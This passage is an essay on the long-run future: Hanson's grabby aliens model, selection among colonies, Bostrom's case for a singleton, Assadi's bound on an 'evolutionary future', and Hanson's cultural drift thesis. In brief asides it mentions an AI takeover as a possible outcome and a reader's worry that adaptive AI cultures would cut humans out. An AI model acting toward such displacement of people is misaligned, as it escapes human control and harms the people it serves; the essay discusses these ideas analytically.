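With these values, grabby civilizations begin about once per million galaxies and already control 40 to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The range is wide even for fixed parameters. The middle half of the possible meeting times runs from 0.49 to 2.2 billion years with a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, and from 0.19 to 0.88 billion years with a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light. The first case also gives a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years.

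Both the puzzle and the estimate of k depend on treating humanity as a random draw from a larger group of civilizations, and researchers disagree about how to do this. S. Jay Olson, whose earlier models Hanson and colleagues simplified, compares two rules in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). The self-sampling assumption favours theories that make humanity typical of a chosen reference class. The self-indication assumption uses no reference class and favours theories under which more observers like us exist.

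Inferring k from our date uses the first rule. Hanson and colleagues note that under the second rule, we should expect more civilizations like ours for each one that becomes grabby. That would make our own expansion less likely than it otherwise seems.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises the separate worry that the model is hard to reconcile with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe looks much the same everywhere at large scales. The model puts us in an empty region while aliens have filled many others. If the model is right, surveys of very distant galaxies could in principle find the filled regions.

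They would find little if expansion is hard to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects advanced civilizations to spread through small automated probes instead of star-sized engineering projects. A ten-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light carries only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in ten million years.

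Hanson and colleagues allow that aliens may have changed their volumes too subtly for us to notice from afar. In that case we can no longer infer their expansion speed from the empty sky, and astronomers should search for faint circular borders. But the model still requires that we would notice if we were inside an alien volume. We might not notice Ivliev's probes even then, and a few quiet machines per star system might not stop new civilizations from arising, which would remove the deadline.

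### Colonies beyond central control

The grabby aliens model represents a civilization as a sphere that grows at a fixed speed. It does not include wages, welfare or a Malthusian population, so the inhabitants could be poor, rich and idle, or machines that feel nothing. Hanson and colleagues appeal to selection to explain why anyone would expand so steadily, citing the way species and cultures on Earth have moved into empty territory. But they assume steady expansion rather than derive it. They also leave open whether two civilizations that meet will fight or settle on a peaceful border.

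*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* distinguishes selection among the members of one civilization from selection between civilizations. The dreamtime argument depends on the first kind, which Hanson modelled in 1998. This kind of selection works only if colonists are free to differ. Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

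Hanson connects this to grabby aliens in his essay *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. He thinks that within a few centuries a strong world government may be managing markets, population and changes in values. Distant colonies could abandon its rules, let their populations explode and outcompete industries at home. He writes that "colony independence suggests unmanaged colony competition". He also told Wright that a central government could suppress many kinds of competition across a planet or even a solar system, but that this looks much less feasible once people settle other stars.

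Distance is the main reason. A colony fifty light years away would wait at least a century for an answer to any question. For ems who think a thousand times faster than humans, that century would be 100,000 years of experience.

Hanson therefore expects such a government to consider banning interstellar colonization. The ban would have to stop every attempt, because a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo it. One reader of the essay observed that thousands of people escape from North Korea each year, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. Hanson doesn't rule out a lasting ban. He has used one to explain how UFOs could be alien craft even though the galaxy otherwise looks empty, and he gives that idea a prior probability of about one in a thousand.

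A civilization might also expand without giving up control. Ivliev expects the AIs in charge to treat unrestrained copying as a serious danger, and so to build probes that replicate slowly and that the home civilization can shut down. Such probes would spread without competing. Ivliev doesn't show that the controls would survive millions of years of copying and repair, and Hanson's point about a single failure also applies to them. Still, if designers can fix the values of what they send out, losing day-to-day control wouldn't necessarily restart selection.

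Hanson is uneasy about a ban. He told Wright that many of our ancestors from 300 or 3,000 years ago would have been horrified by a detailed description of us, and would have pressed a button to prevent us. He thinks that if we let our descendants become equally strange, they could fill a billion light years with active and passionate lives. He also expects a civilization that stays at home to be at a great disadvantage if a grabby one arrives. But he doubts that the government deciding on a ban would give much weight to a threat perhaps a billion years away.

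## Bostrom's 2004 paper and the dispute over restraining selection

Hanson is uneasy about a government strong enough to forbid interstellar colonization, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from similar economics and concluded that humanity may need one. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) cites Hanson's 1994 essay on the economics of copied minds and his 1998 paper on the colonization race. He also thanks Hanson for comments on the paper, which had circulated in draft in May 2001. Because Bostrom partly built on Hanson's work, their agreement about how competition works is weak evidence that they are right.

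### Two ways to lose what people value

Bostrom attacks what he calls the Panglossian view that we can expect evolution to keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and, lately, longer and richer lives. He objects that survivors see a biased sample. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, those that evolved on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of success. But his main objection is the simpler one that even a reliable trend can end when conditions change.

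He describes two ways this could happen. In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, people upload and copy their minds, and engineers learn to isolate parts of a mind and connect them to parts of others. An upload that can rent arithmetic when it does its accounts has no reason to maintain its own ability to do it. It can also outsource language, and even hire an "executive module" to scan its goals and run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose ground to their rivals. The result could be a rich and intricate society with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, so long as the machines are conscious and their lives can go well or badly.

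Hanson excludes this scenario by assumption in *The Age of Em*, where nobody understands brains well enough to merge or redesign them. His ems remain recognizable people however hard they work. Much of the difference between the two forecasts therefore depends on the engineering question of whether parts of minds work better outside the minds they came from. Bostrom grants that modules might have to fit each other so closely that human-sized bundles stay the most efficient. He compares a network of modules to companies and states, which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of their members, but he doesn't show that the network would lack consciousness.

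In his other scenario, workers stay conscious but do only repetitive drudgery. Humour, art, friendship and play were adaptive for our ancestors but may not be in the future. Bostrom doubts that they would survive as displays of quality, like a peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow. His reasons are that copied minds don't need to attract mates and that an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now ask for bank statements and ignore expensive watches. Some displays also have no value in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

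Bostrom takes these scenarios seriously because he thinks humans are in "evolutionary disequilibrium", which is close to what Hanson later called the dreamtime. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception. Among uploads, copying would make this adjustment almost instant. Bostrom adds that no welfare programme could guarantee uploads an income while letting them copy freely. If a thousand uploads doubled in number every week and each was entitled to $10,000 a year, after 24 weeks they would be owed about $168 trillion a year, more than the whole world now produces.

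The losers in this competition are "eudaemonic agents", Bostrom's term for conscious beings that spend some of their resources on activities valued for their own sake. They might lose everything and die out, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. In 2009 Caplan imagined something like the milder outcome, with families living off a trust while everyone else multiplied, and he found it untroubling. Bostrom calls even the milder outcome a disaster, because competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

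The families in Caplan's example lose nothing they had, so only someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe would consider this a disaster. Hanson apparently does care about it, but he expects the winners to have lives worth living, which add to that total, whereas Bostrom's first scenario contains no such lives.

### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom first asks whether people could stop harmful variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make every copy of an upload exact. But a mind can still change as it learns, adds abilities, combines with hired modules or encounters new ideas, and preventing all that might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Even if they started as a small minority, their copies would eventually dominate.

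The remaining option is to change which traits are profitable. Banning outsourcing would lose its benefits, so Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidize minds that stay eudaemonic. If an outsourcer earned $120 for every $100 that a complete mind earned on the same hardware, taxing one sixth of the outsourcer's earnings would cancel the advantage. He doesn't want to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent, since unconscious robots could make everyone else richer. He doubts that private spending would protect eudaemonic life, because even if a million people wanted it to continue, each could leave the expense to the others.

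One country couldn't keep up such a policy for long. If two countries started with equal economies and the tax slowed growth in one of them from 3% to 2% a year, that country would have less than 1% of their combined output after 500 years. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy long before then. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no rival to fall behind. To keep control of distant colonies, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and pass that desire on. It could also postpone colonization until it knew how to do this.

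Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that either bad scenario is the default, and his case for a singleton applies only if one of them is. He also warns that a singleton could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime, so he treats what we should promote today as a separate question. Hanson agrees that strong central controls could restrain competition, so the two disagree mostly about whether such controls are desirable.

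### Whether anything less would work

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi offers a way to test the claim that only a singleton could restrain selection. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years of these fights, nearly everyone farmed.

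Assadi thinks a world government could prevent an evolutionary future, but so could strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. As an example of coordination, he describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

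Rival powers would find it harder to check on each other. One idea is for them to jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other hadn't sabotaged the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard it is to be sure of that. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but wasn't. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling fakes.

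If coordination became strong and permanent, Bostrom would probably call it a singleton. His definition covers a stable alliance of leading powers and even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. This breadth makes his claim easier to defend, but it also means he isn't necessarily asking for a world state.

Defensive advantage is a more serious exception. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because nobody could yet reach them by ship. In the two-country example, the slower country ends up with a tiny share of output, but it can keep its tax indefinitely if its rival can't invade. It would still lose the race for unclaimed resources, so defence could save eudaemonic agents from extinction without preventing the wider loss that worries Bostrom. Nobody knows whether advanced technology will favour defence. Assadi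 notes that the universe's expansion will eventually put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach, but that is tens of billions of years away.

He uses the three ways of avoiding an evolutionary future to calculate a lower bound on its probability. The bound is the probability of no world government, times the probability of no strong coordination given no world government, times the probability of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the other two. With an invented value of 0.6 for each, the bound is about 0.22. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might fail to restrain competition or eventually collapse.

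The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three are absent. If it were only 80% likely in that case, the bound would fall to about 0.17, and a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would lower it to 0.14. To get the original bound below 1%, each way out would need a probability of about 79%, given that the earlier ones had failed. That supports Assadi's modest conclusion that nobody should dismiss the possibility. The bound doesn't show that such a future would be bad, since his definition covers any outcome that few people would have chosen, including a pleasant one.

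### Hanson's case against holding change back

Some philosophers propose that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should spend a "long reflection" working out what is valuable before it commits the universe's resources to anything. Toby Ord suggests centuries or more, and William MacAskill has mentioned a million years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, replies that small local choices add up within decades to changes that could not practically be reversed. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

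Hanson has said he would prefer an unconstrained age of em to an endless reflection, and that he has little confidence that constraints chosen after a reflection would improve matters. One forum reader replied that the disagreement is simply about values, since the long reflection is meant to protect values that Hanson is willing to see change.

His objection is weaker against Bostrom's singleton, which could permit novelty and intervene only when something threatened its constitution. But as long as minds kept changing, it would have to recognize such threats in time, which probably requires close surveillance. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable, because nobody could compare it with freer neighbours and it could stagnate without falling behind. He also cites Hanson's worry that a world government would "rot", as firms, legal systems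 and software do, with no competitor to replace it.

### Cultural drift

Since 2024, Hanson has worried mainly that selection is too weak. *Our Big Oops*, his fullest short statement of this view, argues that culture has stopped adapting in the areas where people most pressure each other to conform. He calls this cultural drift, in which shared norms and values change and selection is too weak to keep them adaptive.

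In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson explained the mechanism to the blogger Ivan by comparing cultures to companies. An employee can try a new way of writing memos, but not a new rule for firing people. Rules that bind the whole company improve mainly when companies with better rules drive out companies with worse ones, which requires many companies and a real risk of failure. Norms about marriage and children work the same way, he argues, because people won't let their neighbours depart from them much.

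Hanson says that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. They changed slowly, and war, famine or disease soon eliminated those that adopted harmful customs. Governments then merged them into one or two hundred national cultures, and over the last century the world's elites have formed a single culture of their own. The economy now changes much faster, activists win admiration for changing norms, and cultures hardly ever die. Technology and business practices still improve quickly because individuals and firms can vary them freely.

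Hanson sees falling fertility as the clearest symptom. He expects population to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop as it does, after little more than another half century's worth of progress at past rates. Fast-growing insular groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would then take over within a few centuries.

This changes the dreamtime argument considerably. In September 2024, Hanson wrote that when he wrote his 2009 essay he had noticed the loss of variety and selection, but not that culture was also changing faster. He also hadn't thought much about how the effects would build up during the dreamtime, or how painful it would be to restore selection. He now thinks abundance could undermine itself long before the economy nears its physical limits, by removing the pressures that kept culture adaptive. Abundance could also return, since *Our Big Oops* predicts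 that the descendants of today's insular groups would build another rich, peaceful monoculture and then drift as well.

If Hanson is right, a singleton with one shared culture would be especially vulnerable, because no outside competitor could replace it if its values went wrong. Bostrom suggests that individuals could give trusted agents the power to undo changes to their minds that they wouldn't have approved of beforehand. That might keep values fixed, but it wouldn't help if the original values were maladaptive.

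### Why Hanson now hopes for AI

Hanson thinks human-level AI or ems could solve the problem if they arrive before civilization declines. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that their wages would fall to subsistence, so that poverty and conflict would again eliminate badly adapted cultures. He is less sure about variety, because cheap travel and communication would push digital minds towards a monoculture too. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* adds that people who would never let capitalism reshape their own families might let it reshape AIs. But people might prevent this if they love AIs enough to protect them from the market, or fear them enough to bind them to human culture.

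Bostrom fears nearly the same process that Hanson hopes for. Hanson welcomes it because "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to survive. The podcast host Faggella, in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, presents this as Hanson's test for whatever comes after humanity. But survival is only a necessary condition. The mindless outsourcers would pass the test, and Bostrom points out that a plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than its victims, but its victory would not be good.

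A reader of Hanson's blog made the related complaint that he uses "adaptive" in several senses. It can mean that a culture spreads well, helps its members have children, or makes an AI profitable enough for its owner to run more copies. The reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

Other critics question the drift thesis itself. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which Ivan's blog published after the interview, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that innovation will collapse. Hanson relies on growth models in which new ideas depend on population, and the economist Charles Jones says the results of his own model "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation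 less dependent on population size. Boyd said he would worry more if the population were down to 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Even if Hanson is right about the economics, AI could do research that a shrinking population no longer does, as he accepts.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture whose members have stopped having children, selection has worked as it should. The losses Hanson names, such as liberal values and centuries of innovation, matter to people in the present culture. The objection doesn't challenge his forecast, but it shows that his alarm depends on values he wants to keep, and adaptiveness alone can't justify keeping them.

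Hanson comes closer to admitting this in his latest proposals. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he describes the urge to restrain competition through norms and government as a habit inherited from hunter-gatherer bands, and argues that it has led modern elites to over-regulate nuclear power, genetic engineering and AI. To test this, he had three language models list and classify a hundred Western cultural changes for each of several periods. Of the changes they could classify, 89% of those in the last century were towards forager ways, compared with 37% of those between 1400 and 1726. This is weak support because the models chose the changes as well as classifying them, and restraining competition can still be sensible even if the urge to do it is inherited.

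But Hanson also hopes to save much of the present civilization by having governments use prediction markets to pursue sacred goals that would fail if civilization collapsed. Like Bostrom's taxes, this would be a deliberate attempt to decide which ways of life succeed, though Hanson would let many smaller polities try it separately.
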